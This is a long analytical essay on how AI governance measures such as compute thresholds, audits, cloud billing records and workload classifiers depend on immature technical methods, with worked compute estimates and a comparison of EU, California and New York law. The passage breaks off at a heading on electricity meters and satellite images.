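# Which AI governance proposals depend on unsolved technical problems

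## What does it mean for a policy to rest on an unsolved technical problem?

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and procedures through which people make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Much of the recent work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and a good deal of it depends on technical methods. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to train it. That rule works only if someone counts the operations and the regulator has some reason to believe the count. Other proposals call for a test that reveals whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or for a hidden mark that stays in a picture after a user edits it. Some of these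 techniques exist today, some work only when the people being checked cooperate, and some don't exist yet.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where governments can act

A developer needs data, skilled staff and compute (computing power and the chips that supply it). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

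The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In pre-training, the first major stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Post-training then refines the model through further examples in a particular domain or rewards for good answers, using less compute and more human labour.

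Next the developer builds a product around the model, with a chat window, content filters and access to tools, and deploys it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Running a trained model is called inference. For about a decade most gains in capability came from larger training runs. More recently developers have also gained a lot by letting models compute for longer during inference and write out intermediate steps before they answer, so what a model can do now depends partly on what happens after training.

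A government can act at each of these points, but not equally well. Policy has tended to focus on compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a state can block exports of advanced chips. It is also quantifiable, so a law can specify an amount. Training data, algorithms and finished weights are much harder to detect, restrict and measure. Once a developer publishes weights, most of the later points of control are lost too. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall published weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that they can run the model where no one is monitoring it.

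The main proposals attach to different points along this path.

| Proposal | What it would do | What somebody must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Legal duties apply to a model or its developer above a set amount of training compute. | Count training compute and notice undeclared runs |
| Capability evaluations | Testers look for dangerous abilities, and the results guide the decision to release. | Draw out a model's full ability in a test |
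| Licensing | A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. | Judge from evidence whether a model is safe enough |
| Rules for open-weight models | Developers owe safeguards that should hold after the weights leave their control. | Build safeguards that survive modification |
| Watermarks and provenance labels | AI providers put a hidden pattern in generated content or attach a signed record of its origin. | Recognise the mark after editing, without false alarms |
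| Chip tracking | Authorities keep track of where advanced chips are. | Confirm a chip's location from a distance |
| On-chip verification | Hardware produces signed evidence of the work it has done, or refuses unauthorised work. | Trust that evidence while the owner has physical possession of the chip |
| Verified international limits | States agree to restrict AI development and check one another's compliance. | Detect a violation that a state is trying to hide |

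Real proposals often combine several rows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, using compute to decide which systems those are, and denying the newest chips to any company that refuses. It is attractive partly because it burdens few firms. Only a handful can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. The scheme also has all the technical requirements of thresholds, licensing and chip control.

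### Technical assumptions, and how much hangs on them

The right-hand column of the table lists technical assumptions, which are claims that something can be measured, detected, proved or enforced. A policy needs these claims to be true in order to work as described, but laws seldom state them. Ansari finds three behind the AI Act's threshold: that developers can reliably measure or report training compute, that 10^25 FLOP separates riskier systems from less risky ones, and that the number will stay useful as the field advances. Only the first is about measurement. The other two are about how compute relates to danger, so measuring compute perfectly would not settle them.

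Even the first assumption is weaker in practice than it looks. The AI Act relies on developers' own figures, as did the US reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ansari found no independent technical mechanism for checking such figures in the EU, the US or the UK. The AI Act operates without one, so it matters how heavily a policy depends on the missing technique. Three grades are enough to sort most cases.

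A technique is **necessary** if the policy fails without it. For example, some researchers propose "region locking", in which a chip stops working unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted place, and this requires a reliable location check. A technique is **helpful** if the policy works less well without it. Software that recognises AI training from power draw and network traffic would help a regulator catch a company that failed to report a run, but a reporting rule can still operate on companies' declarations alone. A technique is **replaceable** if something else can do the same job. An export authority that wants to know whether a buyer still has its chips could check their location remotely or send an inspector to the data centre to count them. Inspection needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour and gives only a snapshot, whereas a remote check could be continuous.

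Remote location checking appears in both the first and last examples, with opposite grades, because the grade describes a technique's role in a particular policy. A legislator can sometimes lower the grade by rewriting the rule, which may be quicker than waiting for the research. But on-site inspection can only replace remote checking if inspectors are allowed in. A method that is replaceable at home, where the state can compel entry, may become necessary in an agreement with a rival that refuses visits.

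### How mature is the technique?

We also need to know how far off a missing technique is. Engineers often describe this with technology readiness levels (TRL), a nine-step scale from NASA that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in use. Ansari compresses these into four steps for AI governance. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a follow-up on governing inference, adds rough time estimates for the middle two.

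| Level | Meaning | TRL | Rough time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | 7–9 | Available |
| Near-term | Needs engineering effort but no fundamental research | 4–6 | 2 to 3 years |
| Requires R&D | Technically plausible, but no working prototype | 2–3 | 5 to 10 years |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear path to implementation | 1 | No estimate |

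*Beyond Training* gives its top label, "currently deployable," to mechanisms that would run on commercial technology a major provider already operates. The label doesn't mean that a mechanism would satisfy a regulator or withstand someone trying to defeat it, which the paper assesses separately. For example, a cloud company's billing records already exist and contain much of what a regulator would want to know, but the company designed them to charge customers.

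The ratings are also judgements. Those in the hardware paper come from one author's reading of published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagree, and secret work at chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further along. For the inference paper, a second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it falls to 0.53 under a stricter way of counting disagreements, and seven items is a small sample. The ratings are good enough to tell a product from an idea, but I would not rely on them to separate two neighbouring levels.

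### The same technique against a cheat

A single rating can still mislead, because how well most of these techniques work depends on how the inspected party behaves. Ansari reports that classifiers for recognising AI training reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the data came from a setting in which nobody was hiding anything, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their computing. Ansari therefore rates the technique twice, as currently deployable in cooperative settings and as near-term for a version that resists evasion.

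Auditing shows the same effect over a wider range. Whether an outsider could audit an AI company in January 2026 depended on how much the company might lie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an outside auditor could give. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system, largely trust the company's statements, and would miss any intentional concealment. At the second, they gather their own evidence over months, which exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level involves years of continuous access and catches most concealment. Only the fourth aims to detect determined deception by a well-resourced company or state, using surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and destructive testing of sample chips. In January 2026 the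 first level was achievable, at perhaps $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. Brundage and colleagues called the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though they thought the fourth might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The contrast is even sharper for controls on inference. In *Beyond Training*, fifteen of the twenty mechanisms count as currently deployable when a cooperative company is serving users of low or moderate skill. Against a state that runs the models itself, none of the twenty is adequate and only three give partial coverage, mainly because most of the controls sit on a commercial provider's platform, and a state with its own data centres does not have to use one.

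"Hostile" also covers a range of adversaries. Ansari's hardware paper distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and nation-states, and argues that governance hardware does not need to be unbreakable. For firms and non-state groups, it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. For states, the aim is that tampering leaves traces an inspector can later find, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. This seems right to me for treaties that allow inspection, and it makes the engineering goal easier to meet, but it helps much less where nobody can examine the chips afterwards.

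### Where the question comes from

Researchers began to study these dependencies as a distinct subject around 2024. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and identified proposed actions that needed technical tools beyond the state of the art. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can identify where a government needs to intervene, for instance by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can also inform a choice between policies and enhance the options by providing new means of enforcement or compliance.

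Their taxonomy crosses things a governing body might need to do, which they call capacities, with the parts of AI it might do them to, which they call targets. The targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Four capacities apply to each target:

- assessment, or evaluating a system and its effects
- access, or letting outsiders examine systems and data without unacceptable costs to privacy
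- verification, or checking claims that a developer makes
- security, or preventing theft, tampering and unauthorised use

Two more capacities apply to all the targets. Operationalisation turns legal and ethical aims into concrete procedures and standards, and ecosystem monitoring tracks how the field is changing. Under this scheme, testing a model for dangerous abilities is assessment of models, checking a reported total of training compute is verification of compute, and protecting weights from theft is security of models. Watermarking is one of the paper's opening examples of a policy that rests on an unsolved technical problem. The EU, the US, the UK and the G7 had all taken it up, but it was unclear whether existing methods could do what policymakers wanted or would still work as AI improved.

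The think tank interface, in a summary of the paper, sorts the shortfall into missing information and missing tools. The AI Act's threshold has both problems, since nobody can independently check the reported figure and researchers dispute what it indicates about risk. Reuel and colleagues do not say whether the problems they list can be solved, and they describe many of the tools as hypothetical, so a catalogue of this kind also needs a scale showing how mature each tool is. They also warn against expecting technical fixes to settle social disputes. Some of the tools could also do harm. Hardware that lets a regulator see who is training a very large model might also let a government spy on people using the same chips legitimately.

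### Obstacles that engineering does not remove

A technique that works may still go unused for political or legal reasons. Remote disablement, which would let an outside authority shut down a chip after its sale, needs research before it is secure, but Ansari describes the principal objection as "political, not technical". Few countries will want to fill their data centres with chips that a foreign government can switch off. Ansari therefore rates the idea "requires R&D" technically and "speculative" politically. Cloud providers could log individual queries to a model in great detail, but Ansari notes that it is unresolved whether privacy law, including the EU's data protection regulation, would permit monitoring as detailed as effective enforcement requires.

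Detection also achieves little when no one has the authority to act on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) separates tools that make chips traceable from the export controls, production caps and licences that provide this authority. If a registry shows that a thousand chips are missing, nothing further happens unless a law makes their disappearance an offence.

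Political difficulty is also separate from technical difficulty. Experts questioned for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) about the future of European AI governance regarded the most desirable policies as some of the least feasible. For example, they strongly supported antitrust measures against concentrated power in AI, but predicted that governments would struggle to keep pace with the technology. Antitrust measures do not depend on technical advances such as better chips or watermarks.

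Some assessments don't separate technical difficulty from political difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) grades methods as high, medium or low in feasibility, where medium means that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. A low grade can mean either that the engineering is very hard or that the method is politically unworkable, and someone deciding whether to fund research needs to know which. The paper also assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, an assumption it calls very optimistic. Even with that much political will, research and development accounts for most of the estimated delay for most methods. Methods that need new chips take even longer, because the chips have to be manufactured and sold in large numbers before they make up much of the world's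 computing power.

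## Does training compute pick out the models that need regulating?

Compute thresholds are already law in the EU and some US states. Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as testing, incident reporting or publishing a safety framework. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have since passed. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, and add a revenue test.

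| Law | Compute test | Other test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes systemic risk | The Commission can also designate a model on other evidence, such as benchmarks | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations, a model counts as a frontier model | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
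| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the New York revenue figure and start date. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline attributes the changes to missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight, neither of which concerns the compute threshold.

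Like the European threshold in Ansari's analysis, all these laws depend on a reliable count of training compute, a link between compute and risk, and a cutoff that stays useful over time.

### Counting the operations

For an ordinary pre-training run, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the work per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations. So a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

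6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This amount of training compute is well above the European threshold and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer would have to train the same model on roughly 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe an architecture-based approach, which includes 6ND, and a hardware-based one. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. For example, 16,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, running at 40% of that speed for 65 days, also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The achieved share is the method's weak point, because changing it from 40% to 30% lowers an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.8 × 10^25, which moves the run below the European threshold.

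The formula is easy to misapply to "mixtures of experts", a design used in many recent models in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, N should be the number of parameters used for each token. If that is 40 billion out of 400 billion, the training compute in the example falls to 3.6 × 10^24, which puts the model below both thresholds. An outsider who knows only the advertised size would overestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

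A clear accounting rule would solve most of these problems. It's harder to decide what to count beyond pre-training. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, European providers must count all computing that directly contributes to updating the parameters, including synthetic data generation, in which one model writes training text for another. But developers throw away much of the text they generate. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. That takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer keeps a tenth of the text and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a new model on it, the total is 1.3 × 10^25 when all the generated text counts and 5.8 × 10^24 when only the retained text does. Only the first total is above the European threshold.

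Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The model writes many attempted solutions to a problem, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful kinds more likely. Much of the compute goes into writing attempts, and some attempts never change the weights, so a strict reading of "directly contributes" could leave out the compute used for those. The AI Act's recital is broader and covers all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't prescribe a way to count its compute. As developers shift more of their compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, 6ND accounts for less of the total.

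A compute threshold cannot work unless compute can be counted, so this assumption is necessary. If the developer cooperates, counting is currently deployable for pre-training and near-term for the rest, which needs an accounting standard rather than a scientific discovery. If the developer falsifies its records, counting requires R&D, because it would take something like tamper-resistant counters built into chips. An accounting standard also doesn't help with a training run that nobody declares.

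### From compute to danger

The case for using training compute rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use one from DeepMind's 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, in which prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Ten times more compute then cuts the error by about 29%. Few other things a regulator could know before a model exists predict its performance as well.

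Prediction error doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. It measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over the test data, so a large improvement in one narrow field barely changes it. A specialised model can be dangerous in its field with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train frontier models. For this reason, the revoked US reporting rule set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

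Developers can also make a general-purpose model more capable without a matching increase in its total training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four such techniques, each of which could become a legal loophole.

| Technique | What the developer does | Effect on compute | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | Usually costs under 1% of pre-training | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
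| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one | Saves up to about 10× | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Saves 20–76% | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
| Inference compute | Lets the model compute for longer on each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more inference saves about 100× in training | Consider inference as well as training |

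**Fine-tuning** is a gap mainly when a different company does it. Both the AI Act and SB 53 count a developer's own fine-tuning. But under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model above, one-third is 1.2 × 10^25, so another company could use more compute than the European threshold to modify the model and still not count as its provider.

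Pistillo and Villalobos would set the threshold at 15%. In the Chinchilla data, results vary by about 1% by chance, so 2% is the smallest improvement that one can confidently call real, and achieving it takes 14.4% more compute. This threshold is a sensible way to separate disguised retraining from routine adaptation, but it is much worse at finding dangerous fine-tuning. Their paper cites a method that sharply improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also reports fine-tuning by lawyers' clients that quickly changed what open-weight models could do, with modest datasets and compute far below one-third. A threshold set at any percentage of compute is unlikely to catch such cases.

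**Model reuse** is the most serious of the four problems for a compute threshold. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and needed about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher. The reduction varies a lot, and in one set of experiments the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators consider a reduction of up to ten times. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and fall under the European rules.

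However, a distilled student is generally about as capable as its teacher at best, so some developer still has to do a large training run to reach a new level of ability. The threshold would cover that developer but miss those who later distill its model. This is less reassuring for a related technique called kickstarting, which uses a teacher only to speed up early learning and allows the student to surpass it.

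Model expansion matters mainly for models whose training compute is near a regulatory threshold. In the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP example, a 76% saving would reduce the compute needed to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold for the European presumption. A 20% saving, the low end of the range, would leave it well above that threshold.

**Inference compute** is the hardest to write into a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The developer has to pay for the extra inference with every answer, so this approach suits a few valuable questions better than serving millions of users. Users can also decide how much inference compute to use long after a model's release, so a regulator has no single figure to add to the training total.

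All the savings in the table are rough estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes, and they call for work that measures the savings directly. Regulators can already use compute as a rough guide to general capability when a cooperative company builds a general-purpose model in the usual way. Correcting reliably for a developer who designs a model to stay under the compute threshold requires further R&D. In both cases, compute is not a usable measure of a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

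### What a fixed number is worth after two years

Even if every developer counted honestly and used none of these techniques, a fixed threshold would stop corresponding to the same level of capability as algorithms improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure this improvement: how much less compute it takes to reach a given capability, and how much more capability a given amount of compute produces. Both changes let models below the threshold reach capabilities that once required exceeding it.

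A recent estimate of the rate comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). It uses data from METR, a group that tests AI systems, on the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The calculation treats progress in task length as the joint result of more compute and better algorithms:

growth in task length = effect of compute × (growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

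All the growth rates are logarithmic. Three of the four quantities are observable, and solving for the fourth shows that the compute a developer needs for the same result falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year.

At this rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 12 over two years. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when a legislature chose its threshold would then take only about 8 × 10^23. A developer could use just under 10^25 FLOP to reach a capability that would have required 1.2 × 10^26 at the start. The AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, so at this rate the compute needed to reach a given capability had fallen by a factor of ten before enforcement began.

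The exact factor is uncertain. The paper measured the effect of compute on only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds an efficiency gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, where an earlier study had estimated 22,000. Spread evenly, the lower figure is about 2.3 times a year, or 5 times in two years. But the gain was very uneven. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from a single change, the move from an older network design to the transformer. For very small models, the ten-year gain might be only 20 times. A law that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage every year could therefore be badly wrong in any particular year.

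Ansari reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, or about 16-fold in two years. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and knew of none above 10^26. By late 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

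The two trends are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. A legislator who worries about a fixed level of danger should lower the number over time, since reaching that level takes less and less compute. One who wants to regulate only the frontier should raise it. Much of the current argument in Washington is about which of these purposes a threshold serves. Sacks objects to a draft federal bill that he attributes to the AI company Anthropic and that sets a threshold of 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably right that it would cover more companies over time, because ordinary companies' training runs will grow too. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether a model that was alarming in 2024 is still dangerous once many companies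 can make one. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, which would make sense if the law is meant to regulate only the frontier.

The assumption that one number will stay meaningful is false on either reading, but a law doesn't have to rely on it, because the legislature can provide for revision. The Commission can change the European figure through a delegated act, without a new law. Revision is harder in California, where the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes but the legislature has to pass them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation while narrowing SB 53 to meet opposition.

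An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, tried to avoid the problem. A May 2024 draft covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have held the capability standard constant as the compute needed to reach it fell. The final bill replaced this comparison with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, which a state agency was to update from January 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Regular revision of the threshold by experts is currently deployable, but an automatic formula requires R&D even with cooperative developers, because published estimates of two years' progress differ by more than a factor of two.

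### Is a rough filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments have adopted will fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that many techniques greatly improve performance but add nothing to training FLOP. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who points out that a threshold rewards companies for getting under it whether or not their models become safer.

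*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the main defence of using compute, appeared two months before Hooker's paper. It describes compute as an initial filter that identifies models that deserve a closer look, after which other evidence, such as capability tests, should decide what the developer must do. On this view, compute has to be easy to calculate, available early and seldom wrong about which models are clearly too weak to matter, but it doesn't have to measure risk. It does well on the first two requirements. Developers plan their compute budget before training starts, which is why the AI Act can require notice within two weeks of when it becomes clear that a model will cross the threshold.

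How well this answers Hooker depends on which kind of mistake the filter makes. If it includes a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests and paperwork, a cost that seems acceptable on Heim and Koessler's argument. If it misses a dangerous model, the later tests never happen, which is more harmful. Distillation, targeted fine-tuning and better algorithms all lead to this second mistake, so treating the threshold as a filter does not remove the problem. It does suggest setting the threshold low and keeping the duties just above it light.

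A law that uses a compute threshold also needs a way to cover models that need regulating but fall below it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model with high-impact capabilities even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 has no such provision, and the Assembly's analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. Hooker's criticism therefore applies much more strongly to California's law than to the EU's, although the Commission still has to learn about a small but dangerous model before designating it.

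### Revenue and capability as triggers

Revenue is the main alternative already in use. It is much easier to verify than compute, since accountants and tax authorities check it for other reasons, and distillation doesn't reduce it. A revenue test also addresses Sacks's worry about start-ups. The California legislature raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before it, which left very few companies subject to the full set of duties.

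A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but is less closely tied to danger than training compute is. A laboratory with rich backers could train a frontier model and give it away before earning anything. Under SB 53, it would owe the basic duties that apply to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but would not have to publish a safety framework. The heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, so the revenue test makes the law easier to administer but could also exempt the developer of a dangerous model from those duties.

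A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a longer list of criteria to identify large developers. Besides 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, the list includes $1 billion in capital raised for AI and $500 million in annual research spending. Either of the last two would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The measure has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

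A capability trigger of that sort comes closest to what legislators care about. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A capability rule would treat a distilled model and a large one equally if they could do the same things, and it wouldn't go out of date as algorithms improved. But it needs a reliable test, which can only be run once the model exists. By then, someone may have stolen the model or the company may have started using it internally. The compute figure is available months earlier. The two triggers work better in sequence than as alternatives, with a low compute threshold determining who must test and the results determining what follows.

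California may be moving away from compute thresholds for some purposes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November 2026 for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would depend on what a company does with its models, whatever their size, so the state wouldn't need a FLOP count. It would have to define how much human involvement is enough and find out how much there was, and a company's research process is harder to observe from outside than its spending on computing.

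## Can a regulator find a large training run that was not declared?

The laws in the previous section rely on developers to calculate and report their own training compute. If a company trained a model above the European threshold and did not report it, the regulator would have to discover the run through someone else's records, the electricity it used, or the building that housed the chips.

### What a cloud provider already knows

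Many developers rent their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers could tell a regulator without reading a customer's code or data. To bill a customer, a provider has to record which chips the customer used, how many, and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the time used and the chips' top speed gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. This is the hardware-based estimate from the previous section, except that someone other than the developer makes it, and the customer can hardly falsify the inputs.

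Billing records also greatly narrow the search. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% of that, a customer needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, or 3,200 chips to reach 10^25. Few customers rent that many. But the records don't show whether a customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or served an existing model to the public.

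They also don't show who the customer really is. Banks address this with "know your customer" checks, and the US Department of Commerce proposed similar checks for foreign cloud customers in early 2024. Providers already hold names, payment details and addresses, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this. They suggest borrowing the deeper checks that banks use for risky clients, which can include investigating a company's ultimate owners, because so few customers rent frontier-scale clusters. Ansari rates identity checks as near-term. A single provider could start them now, but a customer it turns away can go to another provider.

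The larger gap is that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. A law can require an in-house computing division to keep the same records as a cloud company, but the regulator would still be relying on the AI company's own reports.

### Telling training from other work

Once a regulator or provider knows that someone is using thousands of chips, it can try to infer from outside what the chips are running, using classifiers trained on labelled examples of power draw, memory use, temperature and similar signals.

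The 95% accuracy that Ansari reports comes from data on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) produced the labelled data by running 3,430 jobs themselves, using ten common families of neural network on one type of chip, and recording seven sensor readings from each chip. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then summarised each recording by averages and variability over successive stretches of time, and their best classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy.

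These classifiers identified which kind of network a job used, although Ansari describes them as detecting AI training. Every job in the labelled set was deep learning, so the classifiers did not have to distinguish training from other work, such as climate simulations or video rendering. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, one for each chip, and the team seems to have divided these at random between training and test data. Recordings from the same job could therefore end up in both, which would inflate the results. The study shows that different networks leave different physical traces, but because the researchers ran every job themselves, it provides almost no evidence about a company that disguises its work.

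*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a classifier can identify training from chips' built-in sensor readings. The readings came from nine chip models running training, inference and non-AI work. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

Even that error rate is too high for searching all the work in a cloud. Suppose one workload in 10,000 is a reportable run, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both reportable runs and other work. Out of a million workloads, 100 are reportable, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is about 50,000 false alarms.

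| Classifier and workloads | Reportable runs | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, one million workloads of all kinds | 100 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, same workloads | 100 | 99 | 30,597 | 0.3% |
| 95% accurate, 2,000 very large workloads | 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% |

The second row overstates the classifier's usefulness, because the classifier recognises training of any size and most training runs are small and legal. The last row assumes that the regulator has already used billing records to exclude workloads too small to matter, and that one in 20 of the rest is reportable. The same mediocre classifier is useful there, because it raises only 190 alarms, which an investigator can follow up. So I'd put more effort into the size filter than into raising the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 98%.

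A developer could also disguise a training run. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each time on a classifier that had not been trained on that family. Accuracy averaged 92%, but it fell below 90% for five families and to 43% in the worst case. The classifier did best on work spread over several chips, where it caught at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, although the largest test used eight. The readings also come from the chips themselves, so a regulator who suspects the chips' owner needs some assurance that the owner hasn't altered the readings.

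A sensor outside the chip avoids that dependence. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe clamped around one chip's power supply to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models the classifier had not seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that learns the current drawn by the operator's declared work and flags anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training concealed within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

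This is an impressive result for one chip running a small model. At the same false-alarm rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to look for many chips departing from their declared work at once. The method also needs an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that a corrupted recording can make the monitor later miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

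### Electricity meters and satellite images

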